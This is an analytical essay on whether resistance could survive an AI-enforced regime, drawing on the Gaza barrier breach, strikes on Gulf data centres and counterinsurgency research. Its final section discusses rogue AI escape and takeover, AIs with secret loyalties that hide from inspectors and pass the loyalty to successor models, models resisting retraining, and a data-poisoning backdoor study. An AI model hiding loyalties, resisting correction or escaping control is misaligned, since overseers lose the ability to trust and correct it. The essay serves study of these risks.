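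The limit could also vary by task. A robot that lost contact might keep recording faces for a week but stop making arrests after an hour. Resisters who cut the link would then gain some freedom to move, but the ruler could identify many of them later.

Giving each district its own control centre would also help. With ten centres, the loss of one would stop only 100 of the 1,000 robots. But the ruler would need ten trustworthy commanders, human or AI, instead of one. Robots that operate independently also need more onboard computing power, their own maps and perhaps their own list of wanted people, so resisters who stole one would learn more from it.

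### The Gaza barrier

In December 2021, Israel finished a new 65-kilometre barrier around the Gaza Strip, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. It combined a steel fence more than six metres high with an underground wall to block tunnels. Soldiers in control rooms at nearby bases monitored it through radar, hundreds of cameras and other sensors, and some could remotely fire machine guns mounted along the border. The sensors were supposed to reveal an approaching group early, and the guns were supposed to hold it off until troops arrived.

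At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, began firing thousands of rockets into Israel, and many soldiers took shelter. Meanwhile, drones and gunfire knocked out cameras, remote-controlled guns and communications towers along the border. The operators lost much of their view, and they couldn't use the guns without pictures or a working link. Attackers broke through the fence in dozens of places, and commanders struggled to work out how many had crossed and where they were.

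The Israeli military's main investigations, published in February 2025, found that more than 5,000 people had entered Israel from Gaza, over 1,000 of them in about the first half hour. Only 767 soldiers were guarding the border that morning, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday. Planners had expected a ground attack through eight points at most, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The military concluded that the division responsible for the area had been defeated for several hours. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages.

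A separate military investigation covered the base at Nahal Oz, about a kilometre from Gaza, where some of the operators worked. Only about 90 of the 162 soldiers there were armed. Roughly 215 attackers stormed the base during the morning, killed 53 soldiers and abducted ten. The surveillance system therefore depended on a control room that was vulnerable to a ground attack from across the border.

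Some people blame the disaster on too much faith in automation. The barrier lost many of its cameras and guns within minutes, partly because so many of them relied on a few exposed links. Confidence in the technology had also made it seem safe to keep so few soldiers behind the fence.

Others blame intelligence and staffing, and the investigations give them a lot of support. Israel had obtained a version of Hamas's plan more than a year earlier, but officers thought it was beyond the group's ability. Surveillance soldiers had reported unusual training near the fence. The night before the attack, the military noticed Hamas members switching on phones with Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed the signs but ordered no general alert. The border defence plan assumed that intelligence would provide a warning. In November 2025 a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the investigations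 and concluded that the military had failed to give a warning despite having excellent intelligence.

The failures of intelligence and staffing seem to explain more. Losing dozens of cameras at once is itself a warning, but there were too few soldiers to respond. Several thousand troops on alert could probably have coped without the cameras. The 767 soldiers there were unprepared and would have been in serious trouble even if the cameras had worked. Automation is still partly to blame, because the army might never have accepted so small a garrison without such an impressive barrier.

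The barrier automated much of its surveillance, but a human operator had to choose each target and fire, so the attack did not test autonomous guns. Autonomous guns that survived the first minutes could have kept firing without a communications link, though they might also have killed farmers, Israeli soldiers or hostages. Autonomy would not have helped the guns that the drones had already destroyed. In its early stages, an automated regime would probably look more like the barrier than like a fully autonomous army, with many sensors, some remote-controlled machines and few people.

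Off-duty soldiers, retired officers and local volunteers also went to fight without waiting for orders, some of them driving long distances, though their help came too late for many victims. Centrally controlled robots could not have acted on their own in this way. A ruler could try to build robots that would, but armed robots that decide for themselves when to head for the capital might alarm the ruler as much as the resisters.

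Hamas had advantages that an underground movement would lack. It had governed Gaza since 2007, so it could train thousands of fighters, stockpile weapons and study the barrier for years. Resisters in a city watched by the ruler's cameras would find it very hard to assemble even a hundred armed people.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents out computers to companies and governments. AWS divides the world into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones", or groups of data centres. The zones in a region stand some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Each has its own power, cooling and network (Tom's Hardware, *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers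 in the UAE and Bahrain*), so a region can keep running if one zone fails.

Objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the electricity, including the backup generators. According to the status log of AWS (2026), its main storage service still operated normally. About 17 hours after its first notice about the region, the company reported new problems, which turned out to be a loss of power in a second zone. The storage service, which was built to survive the loss of only one zone, then began to fail.

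The third zone was still working, but customers could not start new computers anywhere in the region. The website and software tools they used to manage their existing computers were failing too. A ruler whose robots ran on such a service might not have been able to use even a working data centre reliably.

The notices for the two zones came 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls their loss simultaneous. To keep both out of service at once, Iran only had to hit the second before anyone had repaired the first, and repairs were extremely slow. An enemy can deliberately disable two separate sites in the same week, which accidents rarely do.

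AWS repeatedly lengthened its forecast for the UAE:

| Date in 2026 | What the company told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery of the first zone is several hours away |
| 2 March | Recovery of both zones will take at least a day |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
| 15 September | Data stored only in the first zone is lost, and work continues on the other two |

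The September notice came 198 days after the first strike. It listed the third zone as affected, although that zone had been running normally in early March. The log still showed the region as disrupted in November.

Bahrain fared worse. In March a drone landed near one facility and damaged it, and in April a second zone failed, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that Amazon can't recover data stored only in that region and will give its next update in early 2027. Amazon also can't restart several of its sites there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

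Most AWS customers recovered much faster than the damaged buildings. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the Gulf, but Chan notes that the disruption stayed local, whereas software faults at AWS had caused outages worldwide. Destroying buildings in one AWS region can do lasting damage there without disrupting the company's other 38 regions.

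A ruler could keep copies of the enforcement software in distant cities or friendly countries, though this would be harder for the most secret parts. The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* argues that the ability to move is of little use to governments whose classified systems are too deeply built into particular sites. A small country may also have nowhere distant to put a backup, and a ruler who keeps one abroad has to trust the host.

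Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, which does use the company's computers. But Just Security, a law and security journal, found no public information on whether the attacks had affected military operations. The attacks are good evidence that redundancy can fail, but they don't show that losing a data centre stops an army.

Underground resisters could not easily copy Iran. Chan points out that the guards, fences and alarms at data centres are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. Iran's weapons flew over these defences, but people on foot would have to get past them. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as part of a strategy for hurting stronger enemies and using up their air defences. Iran was the weaker side in that war, but it was still a state with an arsenal of drones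 and missiles.

A foreign government might be able to attack control centres that resisters could not reach. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, thinks that as more wars involve robots, adversaries may strike the distant command centres and data centres that control the robots (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Local wars could then spread to other countries. A ruler who moved the robots' control centre abroad to protect it from rebels might expose it to a foreign enemy.

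### An AI spread across the world

If the ruler were an AI with copies in thousands of places, even a powerful state might have no good way to remove it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines an extreme case in which an AI has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer considers three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

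Nuclear explosions in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can be sure how much damage they would do without trying it, partly because buildings provide some protection. The United States would also need enough weapons to cover the necessary area. The pulses might hurt humanity more than the AI by destroying power and communications that people needed to fight back. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks avoiding all these problems at once may be extremely unlikely.

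Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading further and prevent its copies from coordinating. But many organisations, a lot of them outside the United States, would have to act together to do it, and data could still travel by other routes. Some ways of shutting it down would disable services that help people find websites, which a clever AI might not need. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and public safety services struggled to function.

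**Specialised AI.** A specialised AI could compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete its copies. It might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. But if people gave it enough independence to win, they might lose control of it too. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the other two, though highly speculative.

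Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and recommends prevention and advance planning with other countries. The paper leaves out strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. In Bahrain, by contrast, damage to a few buildings took a region offline. When a threat is confined to known places, Vermeer thinks local measures would probably be better, such as authorities cutting the power to a group of data centres.

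*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An AI ruler confined to three known data centres would probably belong in the first category. One with working copies on every continent might belong in the second, although its hold on any particular city could still be weak.

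Even if an AI ruler can survive anywhere, it needs electricity, working robots and a way to give them orders in any city it polices. Resisters could therefore stop its patrols for a night by disabling its local forces, without erasing every copy of the AI. But the AI itself would be unharmed and could try to retake the city later.

### Which advantages resisters would have

These cases differ in how concentrated the system was, how much the attack surprised the owner, what resources the attacker had, and how long the owner needed to rebuild.

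| | Gaza barrier | Gulf data centres | Worldwide rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Many devices relied on a few links and bases | Three zones in each region | Very low |
| Surprise | Almost complete | Partial, as the war had already begun | Hard to achieve if many countries must cooperate |
| Attacker's resources | Thousands of trained fighters | A state's arsenal | A superpower's, which might not be enough |
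| Time to rebuild | Hours for reinforcements, days to regain the area | More than six months, with some data lost for good | Possibly short, if copies survive |

Surprise is the advantage resisters would be most likely to have, because they could choose when to act and a ruler cannot keep everything on full alert for years. But surprise would be harder to achieve under heavy surveillance, and the ruler would strengthen its defences after the first attack. Hamas's attack on Israel also shows that surprise may be worth little in the long run, since Israeli forces regained control of the border area within days and then fought a war in Gaza that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians.

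How concentrated the control rooms and data centres are depends mostly on the ruler. They would probably be most concentrated just after a takeover, before the ruler had time to spread out or bury the ones it had inherited. A ruler who wanted tight control might never spread them out.

Underground resisters would almost never have the resources of Hamas or Iran. A disloyal control-room technician could make up part of the difference, and a foreign government with its own aims could make up more.

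Resisters can't do much about the time to rebuild, which depends on the ruler's spare equipment, factories and trading partners. How long the patrols stop matters most to them, and that may be much shorter than the time to rebuild. A data centre can take years to replace, but if its work moves to another city within an hour, the patrols stop for only that hour. Even a week without patrols would help resisters only if they were ready to free prisoners, win over the remaining human staff or take over the government.

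The public also depends on power and communications. The Gulf strikes stopped people from making payments, and a blackout that stopped a ruler's robots could also shut down hospitals and water pumps. People might blame the ruler for failing to protect them, or they might blame the resisters and report them to the police. Losing public support would be especially dangerous for resisters in hiding, because they would depend on their neighbours for food, shelter and silence.

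## Whether an insurgency can survive under automated surveillance

An insurgency is a prolonged armed or clandestine campaign by a weaker side that hides among a population. Most insurgents in history have depended on their neighbours' silence, and stronger armies often fail to defeat insurgents because they can't find them. Automated surveillance could find many insurgents without the neighbours' help, which would make it much harder for a campaign to grow. Small groups might still survive, but a ruler who didn't need public consent or human labour could ignore much of the pressure that has won such campaigns in the past.

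### How the weaker side stays alive

Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, calls the difficulty of telling insurgents from civilians the *identification problem*. An American officer patrolling an Afghan village said two out of ten people there wanted to kill him, and he had to work out which two. The CIA estimated that less than 1% of the nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

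Insurgents are very vulnerable once someone identifies them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action. In Northern Ireland, informers reportedly supplied over two thirds of the authorities' intelligence on the IRA.

If 200 neighbours know where a group is hiding, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling the police in a given month, the chance that at least one will is 63%. If only 20 know, it is about 10%. An insurgency therefore needs almost everyone who knows about it to keep quiet, but they don't all have to sympathise with it. Kalyvas separates what people prefer from what they do, because war makes the two diverge. A Vietnamese farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, and each side would count him as a supporter.

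Insurgents also need somewhere to rest and someone to supply them. In the largest historical dataset on the subject, shelter in a neighbouring country or arms from a foreign government made a large difference to who won, while high ground made no detectable difference.

### Why people inform

In Kalyvas's theory, a ruler punishes people for helping rebels in order to frighten others out of doing the same. This works only if the punishment is selective. If soldiers burn a whole village, loyal residents suffer as much as those who helped the rebels, and the loyal ones may turn to the rebels for protection. Selective punishment requires detailed local information, most of which comes from civilians who denounce others.

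People who denounce a neighbour risk revenge from the neighbour's family or the other side, so they look at who controls the area:

- Where the two sides are equally strong, almost nobody talks, and there is little selective violence.
- Where one side is dominant but the other can still reach people, many civilians denounce others, and selective violence is at its worst.
- Where one side has complete control, it can detect collaboration with the enemy directly. Everybody knows this, so few people try it.

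Denunciations are often false because people use them to get rid of a rival or settle a quarrel. A ruler who believes too many of them punishes people almost at random.

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011). The government chooses how much to spend on public services and on fighting, the rebels choose how much violence to use, and civilians choose whether to tell the government what they know. Fighting gains the government control only if civilians share information, and services give them more reason to want the government to win. From 2007, violence in Iraq fell further in districts where the American military spent more on small reconstruction projects.

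A much simplified version of the civilian's choice is to inform if

*G* > *p* × *H*

where *G* is what the civilian gains if the government wins, *p* is the chance that the rebels discover who talked, and *H* is the harm they would do in revenge. If *G* is worth 10 and *H* is 100, the civilian will inform only if *p* is below 10%. An anonymous telephone call reduces *p*, which may be one reason why Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone coverage spread.

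Rebels can't deter cameras by threatening retaliation, as they can with human informants. If cameras supply the information, the inequality no longer matters, and the ruler no longer has that reason to spend money on *G*. A ruler with enough cameras might also extend Kalyvas's third situation, complete control, to a whole city. That would be worse for resisters than efficient denunciation, because most people would never dare to help them.

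### What tanks did to counterinsurgency

More machinery has not always helped governments find insurgents. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson counted a government win only if it destroyed the insurgency or the war ended without political concessions. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. The win rate for other states fell from 80% to 33%.

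Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Earlier armies took food and fodder from local people, often by force, and in the process learned the local languages, feuds and loyalties. Modern armies bring fuel and spare parts from far away, live on isolated bases and need many of their soldiers to run vehicles. They can cover more ground but meet fewer people, and suffer from what Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation".

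To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided armies after 1917 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group cut a government's estimated chance of winning by half, with a plausible range of 7% to 89%. For wars after 1945 the estimated cut was 61%, but the range extended beyond 100%, which is impossible. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The effect persisted when they allowed for differences between decades, so a broad trend such as the spread of nationalism doesn't fully explain it.

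Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while those that didn't won 41 of 103. Some of this gap probably exists because governments send helicopters to the wars they are finding hardest.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004:

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
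| Patrols per day | 200 to 250 | 169, by a larger force that included the division |
| How soldiers patrolled | Mostly on foot | Mostly in vehicles |
| Lyall and Wilson's verdict | Relative success | Relative failure |

The 101st also set up an anonymous tip line and took Iraqi forces on many patrols. The comparison between the 101st and the 4th Infantry Division fits the theory well, but the 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where an occupying army might have struggled however it patrolled. The evidence on information, which Lyall and Wilson call suggestive, came largely from internal documents, a survey of 25 soldiers and marines, and one author's service in the war.

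*Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* summarises two studies of Iraq by Van Wie and Jacob Walden. Van Wie argues that how commanders use their vehicles matters more than how many they have. When an American armoured brigade arrived in Ramadi in 2006, insurgents controlled most of the city and launched nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to drive them out, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months, and local people helped the brigade find the remaining insurgents.

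Van Wie and Walden also found that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They think soldiers behind armour have more time to check a target before firing. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) examined conflicts worldwide from 1989 to 2016 and found no clear relationship between mechanisation and how many civilians governments deliberately killed. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when government forces were more mechanised. Mehrl suggests that rebels who are losing ground can no longer count on voluntary help, so they use force to get supplies and deter informers.

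Lyall and Wilson's theory seems to predict that a robot police force would be terrible at counterinsurgency, because it would be the most mechanised force imaginable. But a patrol robot could recognise every face on the street, whereas a tank crew in 2003 drove past people without learning their names. Lyall and Wilson found that governments did worse after 1945 where local people spoke more languages, and a robot could speak all of them. It could also walk the same street every day for years. The theory might still apply to trust, since Iraqis told soldiers more when they saw the soldiers taking the same risks as they did, and a robot would not be taking those risks.

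### Whether cameras replace the informer

The best evidence on facial recognition and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined more than 9,000 reports of unrest with records of government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest.

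Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition suppresses protest, because people protest more in suitable weather and the police can't control it. Such weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology does suppress protest. However, the reports of unrest came from news coverage, which Chinese censors may distort. The finding also may not apply to an insurgency against automated enforcement, because street protests are far more visible than underground cells and Chinese police still make the arrests.

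Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) argues that a dictator who doesn't know who the serious opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced surveillance systems at different times and found that the systems led to more arrests of activists and more spending on public security, but less on public goods. Surveillance therefore helped the police and also made the government less dependent on public support.

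The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government's killings during the civil war were more targeted where it allowed more internet access than where it restricted access. Kalyvas's theory would predict this if online surveillance can supply some of the information that informers provide.

China still relies on informers alongside automated surveillance. Minxin Pei estimates in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that roughly 1% of China's population informs for the authorities. In Iran, street cameras did not deter nationwide protests in December 2025, and the government needed human forces to end them.

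Sensors are very good at recording who people are, where they go and whom they meet. Underground groups have traditionally protected themselves by using false names and telling members as little as possible, so that a captured member has little to reveal. Stored footage makes these precautions much less effective, because police who arrest one member can search a year of recordings for everyone who repeatedly met that person, including people whose names the member never knew.

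A list of a prisoner's contacts will also include cousins, colleagues and a barber. Sensors reveal much less about what people intend and whom they trust than about whom they meet. A camera may record two cousins having dinner every Friday without showing whether one would hide the other from the police. Microphones in their phones might reveal this, unless the cousins left the phones at home or avoided the subject. People who expect to be watched also choose their words carefully. In December 1943, French censors in the Montpellier region opened 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the government called terrorism, and 3,976 were hostile to the resistance. Some of the writers may have guessed that censors would read their letters. Kalyvas cites the letters as evidence against common assumptions about French opinion, but warns that such data are rarely fully reliable.

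Guessing at intentions produces many mistakes when few people are guilty. In a city of one million with 1,000 active resisters, software that flags 90% of resisters and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 resisters and 9,990 other people.

| | Resisters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are resisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Software, then a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |

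If the ruler arrested everyone the software flagged, 11 out of 12 prisoners would be innocent. The second check solves most of this problem only if its errors are independent of the first's. Another program that uses the same footage will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, but an informer who knows the family might not. Informers could therefore become more useful once cameras have narrowed a million people down to 11,000, and the ruler would need far fewer of them.

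### Pressure on a ruler who needs nobody

Insurgents who defeat a stronger army usually do so by making the war too damaging or embarrassing for the other side to continue, or by getting outside help, rather than by destroying the army. A ruler with an automated force and an automated economy would be less vulnerable to most of these methods.

| Source of pressure | What it depends on | Against a ruler who needs neither consent nor labour |
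|---|---|---|
| Strikes | An economy that runs on human work | Gone |
| Armed attacks and sabotage | Losses that are painful or hard to replace | Weaker |
| Provoking overreaction | A ruler with poor information, and an audience that matters | Weaker, unless the AI makes many mistakes |
| Foreign aid | An outside government willing to help | Remains |
| Outlasting political will | Voters, allies or soldiers who grow tired | Mostly gone |

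If AI workers replaced strikers, as Forethought warns, resisters could still launch armed attacks, but these would mostly cost the ruler money. Insurgents who killed ten soldiers a day would cause 3,650 deaths a year, which few governments could hide or ignore. Destroying ten $50,000 robots a day instead would cost the ruler about $180 million a year, or 0.02% of a trillion-dollar economy. To do serious damage, insurgents would have to attack things the ruler couldn't easily replace, such as a specialised factory, and the ruler would guard those closely.

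Insurgents sometimes attack to provoke the government into punishing everyone nearby, hoping this will drive undecided people to their side. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* explains that armies resort to indiscriminate violence, even though it often backfires, because it is much easier than finding the right people. Surveillance makes finding them easier, so a ruler would have less reason to overreact. Robots also don't have to shoot first to save their own lives, so Van Wie's argument about armour applies to them too.

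But a ruler who trusted the software in the table above would unintentionally imprison thousands of innocent people. Anyone could be arrested, however loyal, and Lyall and Wilson argue that when guilty and innocent people are equally likely to be punished, joining the insurgents can be the safer choice. The insurgents would still have to offer some protection. Kalyvas thinks indiscriminate violence can succeed when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because people then have nobody else to turn to. A ruler with a fully automated army might be in that position. Images of the violence could still anger foreign governments, but the ruler's own public would have no way to act on its anger.

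**Foreign aid.** A ruler who doesn't depend on its own people can still face insurgents with outside help, because that help depends on what another government wants. In Lyall and Wilson's data, the government's estimated chance of winning was 87% lower when insurgents had both a foreign sanctuary and foreign money or weapons than when they had neither. This effect was larger than that of mechanisation.

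Foreign help for insurgents depends on world politics. According to *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), most civil wars that began during the Cold War were insurgencies, but insurgencies no longer dominated after it ended. It argues that the international system affects how strong rebels and governments are relative to each other. To get foreign help, people resisting an automated ruler would need a foreign power that felt threatened by that ruler and wasn't too frightened to act. No such power would exist if the ruler controlled the whole world. The resisters would also have to get supplies and people past automated borders.

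Foreign occupiers are especially vulnerable to long campaigns because they can lose the political will to fight and go home. In Lyall and Wilson's data, occupation cut a government's estimated chance of winning by 59%. Even the expectation of withdrawal can help insurgents. Officers from the 101st Airborne Division noticed that Iraqis gave them less information near the end of their tour, because people feared exposure and didn't yet trust the replacement division. A ruler at home has nowhere to withdraw to, and robots don't have to be rotated out after a year. People who believe the machines will be there forever have less reason to protect the resistance and more reason to make peace with the regime.

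A long campaign might still wear down the loyalty of the small staff who run the machines, even if the ruler had stopped caring about anyone else's. Resisters could also wait for an opportunity such as a foreign war, a quarrel over succession or a serious flaw in the robots, but they would have to stay organised for years under surveillance.

### Is time running out for revolution?

The LessWrong post *the window for political revolution is closing soon* argues that people will soon lose the power to force a better deal from their rulers. It responds to the idea that mass unemployment caused by AI would create so much unrest that governments would have to share the wealth. In past revolutions, crowds overwhelmed some of the regime's guards, and the others changed sides once they expected the regime to fall. After AGI, the post argues, employers could dismiss strikers without losing production,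 and a hundred more armed drones would replace each one that rebels shot down. Even a generous state might later stop being a democracy, and citizens who could neither fight nor strike would have no way to protect their incomes.

One commenter objected that revolutions don't depend on overwhelming numbers, arguing that the rebels in the American, French and Bolshevik revolutions had at best as many fighters as their opponents and won because they were more united and moved first. The author replied that soldiers who don't turn up to fight shouldn't count towards the regime's numbers. In East Germany in 1989, the security forces were far better armed than the demonstrators but held back when they saw the size of the crowds.

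The commenter has a good point about how revolutions work, but it offers less hope than it seems to, because automation weakens resisters whether revolutions are won by small, united groups that move first or by crowds that make soldiers hesitate. Small groups have to organise in secret, which surveillance makes very hard, and crowds lose their advantage when robots replace the soldiers.

The author goes too far, though, in concluding that the chance of removing an unjust regime "goes to zero". That conclusion assumes that AI has completely replaced human workers and enforcers and does what its owners want, and the author admits that the second assumption may be wrong. The conclusion also leaves out ways of winning that don't require a crowd. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, which is nearly as pessimistic about mass protest, suggests that control over automated infrastructure may eventually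 matter more to a state than taxes from a large workforce. A foreign-backed group that could interfere with that infrastructure might have substantial bargaining power with only a few dozen members.

The "window" in the title would also close gradually. A ruler with robot police but human workers could still face strikes, and one with an automated economy but human police could still face a mutiny. Resisters would therefore have strong reasons to act before the ruler had automated both policing and the economy, and the ruler would have equally strong reasons to hurry.

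## What changes when the resisters are AI systems

Resisters who can no longer strike or mutiny may still have AI on their side. A rival AI could attack the enforcement system from outside. An AI with a secret loyalty could already be working inside it. The enforcement machines could also openly refuse orders.

| | What it could do that people could not | What it would need | What it might achieve |
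|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI outside | Look for software flaws day and night, with thousands of copies | Computing power and a way into the ruler's network | Degrade or disable the system, perhaps capture it |
| Secretly loyal AI inside | Turn on the ruler in every robot at once | Someone to build in the loyalty, and long concealment | Capture the system |
| Machines that refuse | Refuse everywhere at the same moment, without fear of punishment | Builders who trained them to refuse, and a ruler who hasn't retrained them | Disable the system |

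An AI that undermines the ruler won't necessarily free anyone. A rival AI might want power for itself, and a fleet secretly loyal to someone else would put that person in control.

### A rival outside the system

Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as long as an American employee. A copy that also thought ten times as fast as a person would do a month of human work in a day, but the company could then run only a tenth as many copies.

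A rival AI with one ten-thousandth of that computing power, or about 10,000 advanced chips, could run between 100 and one million copies. Even a hundred expert hackers who never slept would be a formidable underground group. But 10,000 chips use about as much electricity as a small town, so a ruler who controlled the power grid would have a good chance of finding them. The rival would be safer abroad or scattered across many stolen computers. RAND's study of a rogue AI found that even a superpower might be unable to remove it from there.

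Copying also creates a risk for the rival. A captured copy of an AI might reveal how all the other copies make decisions and which tricks work on them, whereas a captured human resister may know only a few names.

### Working out who attacked

A government under attack from AI agents may not know who is attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks were reported around the world, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were now taking over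 factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so every group wanted better ways to trace such attacks.

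AI agents are hard to trace partly because an agent's maker, its owner and whoever gave it orders may all be different, and there may have been no orders. The players wanted to know where an agent came from and whether the attack was an accident. Much of the evidence would be on private networks that the government couldn't see. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that even short periods of AI autonomy could make attacks harder to attribute.

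If enforcement robots were sabotaged, a dictator would have an extra suspect, the robots' own AI. If a foreign government had disabled some of the robots, the dictator would want to keep the others running, but if the AI was disloyal, the safest response might be to switch them all off, which is what human resisters would want. Resisters could benefit from this confusion without having taken part in the sabotage, but the dictator might also punish them for it.

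The exercise is stronger evidence that attribution matters than that attribution is difficult, because the designers scripted the difficulty. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials. A dictator with access to every network in the country might find the culprit faster than the American government could.

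### Loyal to someone else

An AI with a secret loyalty, like a human spy, already has the access that an outside rival would have to fight for. Forethought thinks executives at leading AI companies are the most likely to create such an AI, because they have so much control over how their systems are built. Government officials, senior employees and foreign governments might also do it. *AI Integrity* (2026) says terrorists and misaligned AI systems might also tamper with a model, though terrorists could probably only plant material in public training data.

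Few of these people seem like members of an underground resistance. Resisters' best hope might be a sympathetic engineer, or a developer who built the loyalty into the AI systems before the ruler took over.

Forethought distinguishes secret loyalties from *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on a particular cue. A secretly loyal AI would pursue its true master's interests flexibly, including in situations nobody had planned for. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very hard to put such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work and existing methods produced only crude deception. Once AI does the research, an executive could have the work done without telling another human.

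Tests might miss an AI's hidden loyalty because the inspectors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or because the company won't let them see the training data or the model's internal workings. The AI might also behave perfectly until it has a chance to seize power.

When AI systems design their successors, a disloyal generation could build the same loyalty into the next one. The first step is the riskiest for the plotter, since honest AI systems might notice and object. After that, disloyal systems would be doing most of the development and could help to hide the loyalty. They might even build it into several quite different models, so a ruler who bought five types of robot to avoid a shared flaw could end up with five that were all secretly loyal to the plotter.

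The LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that plotters will wait until AI can do the research needed to make models secretly loyal. It adds that further training could erase the loyalty unless the model resists being changed. A ruler who kept retraining their robots might therefore remove a secret loyalty without knowing it was there.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

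Someone who can't control a model's training might still be able to corrupt some of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much data an attacker would have to corrupt. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre.

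The researchers trained 72 language models, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

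Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. In other tests the models switched from English to German or answered harmful requests they should have refused. Anthropic describes the main backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Training on more clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted at this early stage would survive the safety training that normally follows.

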